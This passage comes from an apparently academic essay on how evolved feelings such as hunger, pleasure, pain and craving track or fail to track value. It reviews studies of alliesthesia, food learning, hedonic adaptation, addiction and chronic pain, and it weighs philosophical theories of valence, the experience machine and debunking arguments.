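Shanahan and Kahnt (2022), in *On the state-dependent nature of odor perception*, describe an experiment that the physiologist Michel Cabanac published in 1971. Fasting people rated the smell of orange syrup repeatedly for an hour and found it pleasant throughout. When they drank 100 grams of glucose dissolved in water, their ratings fell steeply over the hour. Cabanac called such changes *alliesthesia*, from Greek words for "changed" and "sensation", because the body's state alters how pleasant the same stimulus feels. Glucose delivered straight to the stomach through a tube had the same effect, so the change did not depend on tasting it.

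Warmth works in a similar way, as *The Response of Human Thermal Sensation and Its Prediction to Temperature Step-Change* explains. A healthy body keeps its core at about 37°C, so someone at 37.5°C finds extra warmth unpleasant. A fever can raise the target to 38°C. The same warmth then feels good at 37.5°C because the body is below its target.

In ratings like these, a hungry person who calls a food pleasant may only mean that they want to eat it. Berridge (1991), in *Modulation of Taste Affect by Hunger, Caloric Satiety, and Sensory-Specific Satiety*, avoided this problem by filming rats' faces. Rats lick their lips and paws when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. After a large meal, or after Berridge put sweetened milk directly into their stomachs, sugar produced fewer licking reactions. Two days without food, but not one, increased these reactions to a bittersweet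 mixture. Gaping stayed the same throughout. Fullness therefore seems to reduce the pleasure of a taste as well as the appetite for it, though Berridge notes that some experiments on people had failed to find the effect.

Some of this adjustment applies to one food at a time. Shanahan and Kahnt describe a study in which people ate as much banana or chicken as they liked. Afterwards, they found the smell of that food less pleasant, but found the smells of the other foods and of rosewater as pleasant as before. This encourages a varied diet, which is useful when no single plant supplies every nutrient. It also helps to explain why people eat more at a buffet, where they can switch to a dish they are not yet tired of.

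Because of alliesthesia, the pleasure of sweetness partly tracks the need for sugar, which makes it a better guide than a fixed liking would be. But this pleasure can respond only to needs that the body monitors, and mostly over minutes or hours, so a person's arteries can narrow for thirty years without making sweet food less pleasant.

### Learning from what food does

Through learning, feelings can also adjust to foods that no ancestor ate. In 1978 the psychologist Ilene Bernstein offered some young cancer patients an ice cream called Mapletoff, flavoured with maple and black walnut, before chemotherapy that causes nausea. According to *The influence of pediatric cancer treatment on taste perception and food hedonics*, they ate it 15 to 60 minutes before treatment. When Bernstein offered it again two to four weeks later, they liked it much less than children who had not eaten it before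 or whose treatment did not upset the stomach.

Children who eat ice cream before chemotherapy can develop an aversion to it, even though the ice cream did them no harm. For our foraging ancestors, nausea after eating an unfamiliar food was good evidence that the food was harmful, but chemotherapy causes nausea whatever the patient has eaten. Knowing the real cause doesn't always remove the aversion. *Classical Conditioning* retells the story of the psychologist Martin Seligman, who fell ill after eating steak with béarnaise sauce. He later learnt that he had flu, but the sauce still tasted bad to him.

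An animal can learn to avoid a food without finding it disgusting. Schier, Hyde and Spector (2019), in *Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance*, gave rats a saccharin drink while infusing one of several substances into their intestines. Rats later avoided saccharin if they had received lactose, which they digest badly, or either a low or a high dose of lithium chloride, which causes sickness. But only the high dose made them gape at the taste, a sign of disgust. The researchers compare the two responses to those of two people who stop eating shrimp, one because it gave him food poisoning and now revolts him, and the other because it gives her hives.

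Animals also learn to prefer flavours that come with nourishment. *Learning of food preferences* (Berthoud, Morrison and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which rats and mice drank one flavour while a sugar solution flowed into their stomachs, and another while they received only water. They later chose the flavour paired with sugar 70 to 90% of the time. This training can turn an inborn dislike of bitter or sour tastes into a strong preference.

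The human evidence is weaker. In *Postingestive reward acts through behavioral reinforcement and is conserved in obesity* (2024), Ribeiro, Fernandes and colleagues gave 52 healthy volunteers two flavours of yogurt to eat at home. One contained about 100 extra calories from a bland carbohydrate, and a thickener disguised the difference in texture. Afterwards the volunteers ate relatively more of the flavour that had come with the extra calories, but they did not rate it more pleasant.

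The rise came entirely from people who had eaten less of that flavour at the start. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that only these people learnt, but this doesn't follow. Suppose the calories raised everyone's preference by 6 points, but chance made half the group score 6 points too low at the start and the other half 6 points too high. In a second test the low scorers would gain 12 points and the high scorers none. The average rise is still evidence that the volunteers learnt something. *A Comparison of Mere-Exposure, Flavor–Flavor and Flavor–Nutrient Learning Strategies* also found that adding energy did not make adults like legumes more, although the dose of oil may have been too small.

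### Railton's argument and the source of the teaching signal

The philosopher Peter Railton builds a general defence of feelings on such learning in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014). He argues that affect belongs to a flexible learning system, which animals use to estimate the benefits and risks of possible actions and to revise those estimates from the results. Many psychologists had instead described intuitive feelings as quick, rigid reactions that people justify afterwards. In humans, the system can also draw on other people's reactions and on imagined outcomes. A nurse who has cared for hundreds of newborns may feel uneasy about one of them before she can say why, and her unease may be well founded even though hospital wards did not exist when human feelings evolved. Railton calls this fit between feeling and circumstances *attunement*. He does not claim that every feeling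 has it, because it depends on good experience.

The simplest version of such learning has one equation. If V is the value an animal expects from an option and r is the reward it receives, then after each try

new V = V + a × (r − V),

where a is the learning rate. With a rate of 0.2, a new food that always gives a reward of 1 rises from an expected value of 0 to 0.89 after ten meals. If the recipe then changes and the reward drops to 0.5, the expected value falls to 0.54 after ten more. The rule works equally well for roots and for instant noodles.

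However, the equation only brings V closer to r. This corrects mistaken expectations of reward, but it doesn't correct a reward that is itself a poor measure of benefit. If r is inherited, the learner still relies on a proxy for benefit that evolved in ancestral conditions.

Berthoud and colleagues describe a synthetic molecule that activates glucose sensors in the gut but gives the body no energy. Mice learnt to prefer a flavour paired with this molecule, but not when researchers blocked the sensors or deleted the gene for one of them. Fructose does provide energy, yet the same strain of mice did not learn to prefer a flavour paired with it. The signal that drives this learning in these mice therefore depends on particular molecules and only indirectly on energy.

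The gut sensor corrects preferences based on taste. Given a choice between glucose and a calorie-free sweetener, mice at first drank similar amounts of each, but within two days they strongly preferred the glucose. Learning can thus correct for a false signal when a more reliable one is available. But nothing in this system would correct for a false signal from the gut.

A defender of Railton can reply that people have many inherited rewards and punishments, which check one another. A drinker may enjoy the evening but also has a hangover, an angry partner and a fear of liver disease. That fear matters most, because it lets knowledge of distant harm affect present feeling. The reply is good when some signal responds to the harm, or when the person understands the harm and finds the thought of it unpleasant. It is weaker for harms that nobody has discovered. The case of Seligman's sauce also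 shows that knowledge doesn't always change a feeling.

New surroundings can disrupt the learning too. *Added flavors* proposes that flavourings lead people to overeat because the same taste no longer comes with the same nutrients. If a strawberry taste comes with 50 calories half the time and 250 the other half, a learner will come to expect about 150 and be wrong every time. This is a hypothesis, but it identifies a requirement of Railton's argument, that experience must contain a pattern stable enough to learn.

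Feelings themselves may not do the learning. Pober, in *Non-Experiential Evaluation*, argues that a feeling exists only while someone has it, so it cannot store the results of past choices. The brain's reward system stores and updates these results, often unconsciously. Pober is criticising a theory of how consciousness evolved, not Railton's view. Railton could accept the point and say that feelings express what the reward system has learnt. But the yogurt experiment suggests that they may not always do so, since the volunteers' choices changed while their pleasantness ratings did not.

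### How far people get used to life events

In models with a moving reference point, people get used to any lasting change. The best tests come from panel surveys, which ask the same people every year how satisfied they are with their lives. *Hedonic capital, adaptation and resilience* (Graham and Oswald, 2010) summarises a 2008 study of German data by Andrew Clark and colleagues, in which widows' satisfaction fell sharply and was back near its old level after two years. Richard Lucas and colleagues had earlier analysed the same survey and estimated that recovery took about eight years on average. Clark and colleagues could not rule out complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child or being laid off. The exception was unemployment, to which men showed little sign of adapting.

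Marriage raises satisfaction around the time of the wedding, but on average the gain fades within a few years. Marriage may still make a lasting difference. Stevie Yap and colleagues (2012) found that British people who married ended up about as satisfied as they had been some years before the wedding, while similar people who stayed single became less satisfied. People also vary widely around the average. Lucas and colleagues found that those who reacted most strongly to marriage or bereavement were often still far from their starting point years later.

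Graham and Oswald cite a study of about 8,000 people in Germany that could not rule out complete adaptation to income after four years, though gains in status still had an effect. This does not show that adaptation to income was complete, because noise in the data could hide a small lasting benefit.

Lucas and colleagues found in 2004 that people's life satisfaction partly recovered after they lost a job, but on average did not return to its former level even once they had found another. Long-term disability had a larger effect in Lucas's 2007 study of German and British panels. Satisfaction fell by 0.4 to 1.27 standard deviations and hardly recovered. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee, who also used British data, estimated that people regained about half of the loss after a moderate disability and about 30% after a severe one. The two disability studies disagree about how much people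 adapt, but people did not adapt fully in either.

Momentary mood may recover more than satisfaction does. Graham and Oswald mention a study in which researchers asked kidney patients on dialysis about their mood at intervals through the day and found them no less happy than healthy people. The researchers had not followed the patients from before their illness, so they could only infer that the patients had adapted. People may also change how they use a rating scale without feeling any different.

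Graham and Oswald explain this adjustment without a moving reference point. In their account, people have a stock of *hedonic capital*, such as friendships, health, self-esteem and meaningful work, which produces wellbeing but wears away and needs constant renewal. Suppose a woman's stock is 100 and a tenth of it wears away each year, so she keeps it level by adding 10. If her husband's death removes 30 and she still adds 10 a year, the stock climbs back from 70 towards 100. If she instead loses her job, and with it the colleagues and daily purpose that helped her renew the stock, she may add only 7 a year. The stock then sinks slowly to 70 and stays there.

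A widow may feel better over time because her reference point has moved, in which case her feelings no longer register a loss that is still there. Or she may feel better because she has made new friends, and her feelings may be tracking a real improvement in her life. Rebuilding of this sort could explain why people recover from many single losses but not from conditions that go on doing damage. Panel data on satisfaction alone can't distinguish the two kinds of recovery, but researchers could check whether the people who recover fastest are those who rebuild their friendships and routines.

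### When wanting grows and liking does not

Addiction can strengthen a desire without changing the pleasure of satisfying it. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review the evidence for a theory they first published in 1993. Most neuroscientists then believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. But when researchers destroyed almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped seeking food or any other reward, yet still licked their lips normally when sugar solution entered their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food more but did not show more signs of enjoying it. Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine drives wanting and that liking depends on other brain circuits.

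According to the theory of *incentive sensitisation*, repeated bouts of drug use make the dopamine system of vulnerable people increasingly reactive, especially to cues such as a familiar bar or a pipe. This change can last for years after the person stops taking the drug. A cue then sets off a burst of intense wanting, even in someone who is no longer in withdrawal and doesn't expect to enjoy the drug much.

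In a ten-year study of drinkers that the review cites, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Treatment for Parkinson's disease provides evidence closer to an experiment, because drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors cause strong new urges in up to 45% of the patients who take them. These urges can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. Some patients also crave far more of their medication than their doctors prescribe, without necessarily liking it more than other patients do.

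Wanting can even operate without awareness. In another study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They said neither button gave them anything, but they still pressed the cocaine button more often.

Rival theories explain addiction by the distress of withdrawal, by habit or by weakened self-control. Robinson and Berridge accept that all of these contribute, but point out that people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended, and that someone who has to find money and a dealer every day is not just repeating a habit. Other critics say that addicts choose to take drugs, since many resist when the stakes are high and many quit by their thirties or forties. Robinson and Berridge answer that a person can be able to resist each craving and still eventually give in. Someone who has one strong urge a day and resists 99% of them has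 only about a 3% chance of resisting every urge for a year.

It is less certain that the theory applies to heroin and other opioids. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, discuss two brain-scan studies of long-term heroin users in which opioids did not raise dopamine, even when heroin produced a high. Two other studies found a rise, but in people who were not dependent on opioids. Robinson and Berridge reply that the heroin users had taken methadone only 24 hours earlier, that short-term tolerance can hide sensitisation so soon after a dose, and that the scans detect only large changes.

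Both points are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can use them to explain away a negative result. A fairer test would be to scan former users after months without opioids, while they look at things they associate with the drug. The euphoria without a rise in dopamine does fit the other half of the theory, that dopamine does not produce pleasure.

If the theory is right, how strongly someone wants something can be a very poor guide even to how much they will enjoy it. This may happen without drugs. Rats are more attracted to a cue that leads to food half the time than to one that always does, so the hours people spend on a slot machine or a chatbot may overstate how much they enjoy it.

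### When pain outlasts the injury

After a burn, even a light touch near the wound can hurt for days. In 1983 the neuroscientist Clifford Woolf showed that part of this sensitivity arises in the spinal cord. When he burned a rat's paw, its withdrawal reflex became easier to trigger and stayed that way after he numbed the injury. Intense signals from damaged tissue strengthen the connections between incoming nerve fibres and neurons in the spinal cord, so these neurons respond to a touch much as they would to an injury. Researchers call this *central sensitisation*, and it normally fades as the wound heals.

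Temporary sensitisation can be useful. Robyn Crook and colleagues (2014) gave squid minor injuries and put them in tanks with predatory fish, which attacked injured squid more than healthy ones. Injured squid were less likely to survive if an anaesthetic given during the injury had prevented sensitisation. As with Nesse's impala, the benefits of a lower threshold for alarm outweighed its drawbacks while the danger was greater.

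In chronic pain, which doctors usually define as pain lasting more than three months, the sensitivity may remain after there is nothing left to protect. About one adult in five has chronic pain. Some cases have a continuing cause, such as arthritis, but in others doctors find no damage that explains the pain.

Researchers disagree about what keeps such pain going. Some think that changes in the spinal cord and brain become self-sustaining. But when Simon Haroutounian and colleagues (2014) injected local anaesthetic around the nerves of 14 patients with pain from nerve damage, the pain in the treated limb disappeared in all of them. In these patients, the pain still depended on signals from outside the spinal cord, but this may not be true of people in pain whose nerves are healthy.

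Learning may also contribute to lasting pain. Marwan Baliki and colleagues (2012) scanned people who had recently developed back pain and followed them for a year. In those whose pain persisted, activity in the prefrontal cortex had been more closely correlated from the start with activity in a region central to reward learning than it was in those who recovered. This could be a cause of lasting pain or an early effect of it. Avoiding movement can then keep people from learning that it is safe, as staying indoors does after panic attacks.

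It is often hard to tell whether a particular pain is a false alarm. A 2015 review by Waleed Brinjikji and colleagues found that among people without back pain, 37% of 20-year-olds and 96% of 80-year-olds had worn spinal discs. So a worn disc on a scan may not be the cause of a patient's pain, and a patient with a clear scan may still have damage that the scanner can't detect.

Some chronic pain seems to respond to a change of belief, unlike Seligman's disgust at the sauce. Yoni Ashar and colleagues (2022) treated people with chronic back pain by teaching them to regard the pain as a false alarm and to move without fear. After four weeks, 66% were free or nearly free of pain, compared with 20% of those given a placebo injection and 10% of those who continued their usual care. Most participants had only mild or moderate pain at the start. Participants knew which treatment they were getting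 and rated their own pain, so some of the difference may reflect what they expected to feel or thought they should report.

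## Whether feelings indicate value or constitute it

The back-pain patients in Ashar and colleagues' trial learnt to regard their pain as a false alarm. An alarm can be false only if it is about something else, such as damage to the spine. Similarly, calling the pleasure of a diet drink a mistake assumes that the pleasure indicates something else, such as energy. If the pleasure indicates nothing and is simply good to have, it can lose its old connection with fitness without becoming a mistake.

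Philosophers disagree about what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant. Some think the experience represents something as good or bad, as a visual experience represents an apple as red, so the experience can be wrong. Others compare it to a command, which people can obey or ignore but cannot be false. On an older view, pleasantness is a way of feeling that is good in itself.

### Valence as a representation of adaptive value

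Carruthers (2023) argues in *On Valence* that valence represents adaptive value, meaning how much something raises or lowers fitness. An animal can represent this without having the concept of fitness, just as it can sense that one group is larger than another without being able to count.

Before a feeling arises, the brain appraises the thing that causes it. Some appraisals are inborn, such as those that make food attractive to a hungry animal. Others are learned, such as those that make a food disgusting after it has made the animal sick. Because these appraisals respond to things that affected ancestral fitness, valence carries information about adaptive value. Carruthers argues that this information explains why valence came to guide choice and learning. On leading theories of mental representation, a signal represents whatever it carries information about if carrying that information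 explains its role, so valence represents adaptive value.

In *The informational profile of valence*, Martínez and Barlassina reply that valence carries far more information about what an animal will do than about the world. They cite a 1976 experiment on alliesthesia, in which the pleasantness of warm and cool things depended on people's body temperature. Someone who knows only that a bath feels pleasant can predict that the bather will stay in it, but not whether the water is hot or cold. Martínez and Barlassina conclude that valence resembles an instruction more than a description.

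This objection depends on which fact about the world the feeling is supposed to indicate. Suppose that the bather is equally likely to be too hot or too cold, and that the water is equally likely to be hot or cold. Learning that the bath feels pleasant leaves the chance that the water is hot at one half, but it raises the chance that the water will bring the bather's body closer to its normal temperature from one half to certainty. Martínez and Barlassina dismiss this combination of bodily and outside temperatures as an artificial mixture of unrelated conditions. Yet cold water for an overheated body and hot water for a chilled one both restore the body's temperature, which matters a great deal for survival, so Carruthers can fairly treat them as a single property.

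### Valence as a representation of what is good or bad for the person

Most people care more about whether something is bad for them than about whether it lowers their fitness. Bain, in *Evaluativist Accounts of Pain's Unpleasantness*, defends the view that an unpleasant pain in the foot represents the foot as being in a state that is bad for the person in pain. On this view, the same pain without the evaluation would still be a pain but would not be unpleasant.

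Bain argues mainly from how pain motivates people. Someone who sees that a boulder is wide will not act on this unless they also want something, such as to get past it, but someone whose hand is in painfully hot water already has a reason to take it out. Bain thinks this is because the pain presents the state of the hand as bad. He also uses the theory to explain why patients with pain asymbolia, who do not mind pain, also fail to react to some threats that they only see or hear about. He suggests that they no longer care about their bodies, so nothing that happens to their bodies can seem bad for them.

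Whether a pain is mistaken depends on what "bad for the person" means. Brian Cutter and Michael Tye, whose version of the theory Bain discusses, define it as a tendency to stop the body from working as natural selection shaped it to. They also hold that a feeling represents whatever reliably caused it in the circumstances where humans evolved. A cut that bacteria made very dangerous for our ancestors may be only moderately dangerous in a clean kitchen, but it hurts just as much. On their theory, the pain in the kitchen exaggerates the danger. Critics reply that if the pain is the same in both places, the cut itself must cause it, not how dangerous the cut is. Bain also considers defining a condition as bad if it frustrates the person's desires, which would make a pain's accuracy depend on what the person wants.

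A more serious objection is that a representation of something bad is not usually bad in itself. A terminal illness is bad for the patient, but her belief that she is ill does not seem to be bad for her, apart from the distress it causes. If a pain merely represents the state of a foot, taking a painkiller is like shooting the messenger. Jacobson (2013) argues in *Killing the messenger* that theories of this kind misdescribe people who treat a pain without treating its cause.

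Bain accepts that unpleasant pain is bad in itself, not only because of its effects. He argues that feeling one's body to be in a bad state differs from believing that it is, because the badness seems to be present in the feeling. He admits that this talk of presence is a metaphor philosophers still have to explain. Cutter and Tye argue instead that pain is bad because people want its unpleasantness to stop. This implies that if someone wanted the unpleasantness to continue, it would be good for her, which is hard to accept.

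### Valence as a command

In *More of me! Less of me!*, Barlassina and Khan Hayward (2019) developed *reflexive imperativism*, the theory that a pleasant experience has the content of a command to get more of that experience, and an unpleasant one has the content of a command to get less of it. The brain's decision-making system weighs these commands against others, so a marathon runner can feel terrible and keep going.

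This theory can explain why people take painkillers. In *Valence*, Barlassina describes someone who eats a hot pepper and gulps milk, knowing that the pepper has done no damage. If the unpleasantness only represented damage, someone who knew this should have no reason to drink the milk. A defender of Bain can reply that knowledge often fails to correct an experience, since a straight stick in water still looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. But people who know the stick is straight don't try to straighten it, so the comparison doesn't explain why people who know their mouths are unharmed still drink milk.

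In *Beyond good and bad* (2020), Barlassina adds the case of a general and a saint. Villagers are cheering them both for saving their village. Both feel proud and see what they did as good, but only the general enjoys the feeling, because the saint believes she ought to be humble. Carruthers answers that the saint has two reactions, a positive one to her deed and a stronger negative one to her own pride. Barlassina objects that she would then feel some pleasure as well, and stipulates that she feels none. Introspection probably could not settle whether someone in her position would feel some pleasure.

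Carruthers's best counterexample is a gruesome road accident. People find the sight horrible but cannot stop looking. If their horror were a command to get less of the experience, it should make them look away. If valence instead represents value, their staring makes sense, because bad things are worth knowing about. Barlassina could say that curiosity overrides the command, but he acknowledges another difficulty. A hungry animal needs an urge to find food, and he does not know what it gains from also having an urge to get rid of the feeling of hunger. His best suggestion is that human ancestors could already imagine future experiences, so decision-making evolved to rely on that ability, even though the pleasantness of an imagined experience is only "an imperfect proxy" for fitness.

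A feeling whose content is a command can still go wrong in one sense, because obeying it may no longer bring the benefits that such feelings used to bring.

### Valence as a felt quality

Many people would say that a headache is bad simply because of how it feels. In an earlier paper, *Valence and Value* (2018), Carruthers treats this view as the main alternative to his own theory. On this view, valence is an intrinsic quality that an experience has whether or not it represents anything. Hedonists who accept this usually add that the quality is good or bad in itself.

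The main argument for the view is that a headache's badness seems obvious to the person who has it, without any inference from its causes or effects. Katz (2008) finds it hard to see how anyone could discredit this apparent perception by tracing it to emotional reactions, as some have tried to do with moral judgements.

The traditional objection is that pleasures do not feel alike. Barlassina contrasts the pleasure of smelling flowers with that of an orgasm, but he also gives evidence that pleasures have something in common. The same brain network responds to food and to money, paracetamol dulls both physical and emotional pain, and people can choose between a film and a meal by comparing how pleasant each seems. This evidence supports a shared element, but that element could equally be a representation or a command rather than a bare quality of feeling.

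In *The Subjectivity Argument against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure*, Broi (2026) discusses another objection. If a sensation counts as a pleasure partly because the person wants or likes it, its value may depend on that attitude as well as on how it feels.

### Four cases

The theories disagree about which feelings are mistakes. Applied to four examples, they give these verdicts:

| Case | Represents adaptive value | Represents what is good or bad for the person | Command about the experience | Felt quality that is good or bad in itself |
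|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness of saccharin | False, because it supplies no energy | False if "good" means helping the body to work; perhaps true for a dieter who wants sweetness without sugar | Cannot be false; usually harmless to obey | Good |
| Sex with contraception | False on this occasion, if no child can result | True if the sex is good for the couple in other ways | Cannot be false; obeying it may be what the couple want | Good |
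| Pain without injury | False | False, because nothing is wrong with the body part that hurts | Cannot be false; taking a painkiller obeys it | Bad |
| Opioid euphoria | False | False if the drug is harming the person | Cannot be false; obeying it repeatedly can be disastrous | Good while it lasts |

A defender of the adaptive theory could dispute the verdict on contraception. Kozuch (2020), in *No Pain, No Gain (in Darwinian Fitness)*, also explains affect as a representation of fitness. If this representation concerns the average effect of a type of event, the pleasure of sex could be accurate even when conception is impossible, because sex in general has led to children, even though most individual acts did not, including among foragers.

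The same choice arises for Nesse's impala. Its fear is nearly always false if it represents the presence of a lion, but it can be accurate every time if it represents a high enough chance of one. Whether a feeling counts as a misfire therefore depends on whether it represents an event or a risk.

Opioid euphoria may be good while it lasts and still leave a hedonist worse off overall. Suppose an hour of it adds 10 units of pleasure, and the withdrawal that follows subtracts 1 unit in each waking hour for two days. With 16 waking hours a day, the total is 10 − 32 = −22. The hedonist can reject the drug because of this total without denying that the euphoria was as good as it felt.

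A feeling can also be both false and valuable. If Carruthers is right, the pleasure of sex with contraception may misrepresent its effect on fitness, but a couple who do not want children have no reason to mind. Bain thinks that a pain in the foot can misrepresent the foot's condition and still be bad in itself. So we can use a theory of what valence is to determine whether a pleasure can be mistaken, but we need a separate argument to show that a mistaken pleasure is worth less.

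### Burnham and Phelan's case against welfare economics

Burnham and Phelan (2023), in *Biological welfare economics*, draw a sweeping conclusion from the evolution of feelings. Their target is welfare economics, the part of economics that evaluates policies by their effects on people's wellbeing. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Welfare economics judges a society by how happy its members are in their own estimation, which economists infer from what people choose and what they would pay.
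2. All human emotions, including the satisfaction that economists call utility, evolved solely because they changed behaviour in ways that raised people's reproductive success relative to others.
3. Pleasure therefore went with success in the conditions where it evolved, but those conditions have changed so much that pleasant things now often do harm and unpleasant things often help.
4. Feelings also fade after the events that caused them, depend on how rivals are doing and give little weight to the distant future, so economists cannot add them up like weights.
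5. People's own estimates of their happiness are therefore poor evidence of how well a society is doing.

Burnham and Phelan try to make the reader doubt that pain is bad and pleasure good by quoting people without at first revealing what experience is being described. One set of quotations, which includes "I wanted to die", comes from women in labour, and another, which includes "I want to feel like this for the rest of my life", comes from drug users. Burnham and Phelan argue that if the world could forget how to make fentanyl, even the addicts would be better off, despite losing what gives them the most happiness.

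The fourth premise does weaken a common method in economics. If a buyer would pay up to $70,000 for a car and gets it for $60,000, an economist credits the buyer with a gain of $10,000. But people often expect a new car to please them for longer than it does, so the gain in happiness may be much smaller than this figure suggests. Burnham and Phelan overstate how far people adapt, though. They recall telling a Harvard professor that people paralysed in accidents return to their former level of happiness, but the 1978 study they cite found accident victims less happy than a comparison group. People in the German and British panels also did not fully adapt to disability.

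Even if economists misjudge what will make people happy, happiness could still be what matters. An economist who accepted the fourth premise could stop relying on prices and instead ask people how they feel a year after buying a car.

The second premise gives even less support to the conclusion. If selection shaped pleasure only because it helped people reproduce, that would explain why people feel pleasure, but not what it is worth to them now. Human hands didn't evolve for playing the piano, and nobody thinks less of piano playing for that reason. Burnham and Phelan themselves make a similar point when they warn against the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of treating whatever is natural as good. They say that people must judge each thing on its merits and not by its history. If that applies to food and medicine, it should apply to happiness too.

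Burnham and Phelan need a standard of what is good for people to judge feelings against, but their standard keeps changing. One of their tables sorts activities by whether they feel good and whether they raise fitness, and it lists college and saving money as good for fitness. But going to college often means having children later, or having fewer, so it may well lower fitness while improving a person's life. Elsewhere, Burnham and Phelan judge outcomes by health, income and length of life. These are sensible things to care about, but they don't follow from biology as the measure of a good life, and Burnham and Phelan admit that they have no replacement for welfare economics.

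A hedonist could agree with Burnham and Phelan about fentanyl, since an overdose ends all of a person's later pleasures and addiction causes great misery. Burnham and Phelan also equate pleasure with dopamine release, which the work of Robinson and Berridge contradicts. If people keep taking the drug largely because they want it rather than enjoy it, their devotion to it does not show how happy it makes them. A woman may accept terrible pain in childbirth for a child she wants, and still reasonably ask for an epidural.

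### Whether pleasure is only a pointer to other goods

The philosopher Matthew Pianalto (2009) argues in *Against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure* that pleasure evolved as a signal that tracks activities that are good for an individual and motivates the individual to pursue them. He concludes that pleasure is valuable because of its connection with those other goods, not intrinsically (in itself), and so hedonism is false. He thinks the same reasoning should apply to pain.

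Selection favoured pleasures that raised fitness, so Pianalto has to show that those pleasures also tracked what was good for the individual. A feeling can raise fitness without tracking the individual's good, as the case of sugar and late heart disease shows.

A hedonist can accept Pianalto's premise and still reject his conclusion, because something can be useful as a signal and also good in itself, just as a dinner bell can have a lovely tone. Evolution may even have made pleasure good to have because that was an effective way to get animals to pursue food and company. Pianalto needs to explain why having a function would prevent pleasure from having any other value, and pleasure's evolutionary history does not seem to provide a reason.

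Pain is the harder case for the view that feelings only indicate value. A fault in the nervous system could make someone's foot hurt badly for an hour even though the foot is healthy. Suppose the pain does no lasting harm and she soon forgets it. If pain were bad only because of its connection with injury, that hour would not have been bad for her in itself, but almost everyone would say that it was. If pain can be bad without indicating anything, it is natural to think that pleasure can be good in the same way.

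His argument is more persuasive for pleasures that depend on a belief. A man may be delighted by the apparent affection of friends who despise him and only want his money. His delight is real, but many people would think his life was going less well than he supposes. A hedonist has to say that the deception does the man no harm if he never finds out and loses nothing else by it.

### The experience machine

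In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people a whole life of such illusions. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes on their brain would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Customers could choose two years of experiences at a time, coming out briefly to choose the next two. Everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would have to stay outside to look after others.

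Nozick thought people would have good reason to refuse to plug into a machine that could give them any experience they wanted, because they want to do things and be a certain sort of person, not merely have the experience of it. If feelings were all that mattered, a life in the machine would be better than an ordinary life with fewer pleasures. As Pianalto points out, this argument suggests only that things other than pleasure are also good, and doesn't challenge the assumption that pleasure is good in itself.

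Theories of valence also have different implications for the machine. If Carruthers is right, most of the pleasures in the tank would be false, because the novel and the friend don't exist. On Barlassina and Khan Hayward's theory, the machine would satisfy the commands in people's feelings about as well as anything could.

Hedonists often reply that people refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with what makes a life good, since they may distrust the machine or prefer the life they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published an experiment that reversed the scenario. He asked students to imagine that a stranger comes to the door and tells them they have been in an experience machine all along, by mistake. They can leave, or forget the conversation and stay.

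De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already living in an experience machine and could choose to leave. Of those told that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay. Half of those told that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco chose to stay, as did 46% of those given no details about their real life. If people cared about contact with reality above all else, large majorities should have left in every version. De Brigard suggested that many people who refuse Nozick's machine are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real.

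This weakens Nozick's argument but does little to help hedonism. The students who stayed may have been thinking of their families and plans, which matter to them for reasons other than pleasure. The prison case shows only that a very bad reality can be worse than a pleasant illusion, which Nozick could accept. And the money may have attracted some of those who chose Monaco.

In a 2014 study, the philosopher Dan Weijers tried to remove these influences. When he gave people a version of Nozick's original scenario, 84% said they would not connect. Another group read about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed himself much more in the machine. They had to choose where he should spend the rest of his life, considering only what was best for him and assuming that the machine would work perfectly. In this group, 55% chose the machine.

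The change from 16% to 55% suggests that much of the usual resistance to the machine comes from attachment to one's own life and from worries about the technology. But 45% still chose reality for a man who would probably enjoy it less. Some of them may have doubted the machine despite the instructions, but it is unlikely that all of them did.

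## Whether evolution undermines the belief that pleasure is good and pain is bad

A woman who burns her hand feels pain and believes that the pain is bad. Theories of valence are about the pain, including whether it can misrepresent anything. Whether her belief is justified is a separate question. Even if her pain represents nothing and so can't be mistaken, her belief that it is bad could be false, or true only by luck.

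A *debunking argument* tries to show that a belief loses its support because its cause is unconnected with its truth. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, gives the example of cult members who discover that they admire their leader only because someone brainwashed them. This discovery leaves them with no reason to think the leader is great, though he may still be.

A debunking argument about pleasure and pain goes roughly as follows:

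1. People believe that pain is bad and pleasure is good largely because natural selection gave their ancestors an aversion to pain and an attraction to pleasure.
2. Selection favoured these attitudes because of what they made animals do, and would have favoured them whether or not pain was really bad.
3. Anyone who learns that a belief comes from a process unconnected with its truth should stop relying on it, unless they have independent support for it.
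4. Nobody has independent support for the belief that pain is bad or that pleasure is good.
5. So people who know about evolution are not justified in holding these beliefs.

"Bad" here means bad for the person in pain, so she has a reason to stop it. Whether anyone else has a reason to help her is a separate question.

The second premise does not apply to every useful belief. If an ancestor saw two lions enter a thicket and one leave, believing that one was still inside helped her because there really was a lion there. Believing that a burn's pain is bad helped by keeping hands out of fires, and the damage fire does to skin is enough to explain why that helped. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* objects that if people can recognise reasons, a purely causal explanation of their ethical beliefs will be as incomplete as one of their competent mathematical beliefs. That may be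 so, but a defender of this view still has to say what recognising that pain is bad explains that an inherited aversion does not.

### Why the argument does not depend on mismatch

Suppose a forager burned her hand in a cooking fire 50,000 years ago. The pain was an excellent guide to the injury, fading as the skin healed, and no change in the environment had made it less reliable. Yet her belief that the pain was bad had the same origin as the belief of someone who touches a hot stove today, so the debunking argument applies equally to both.

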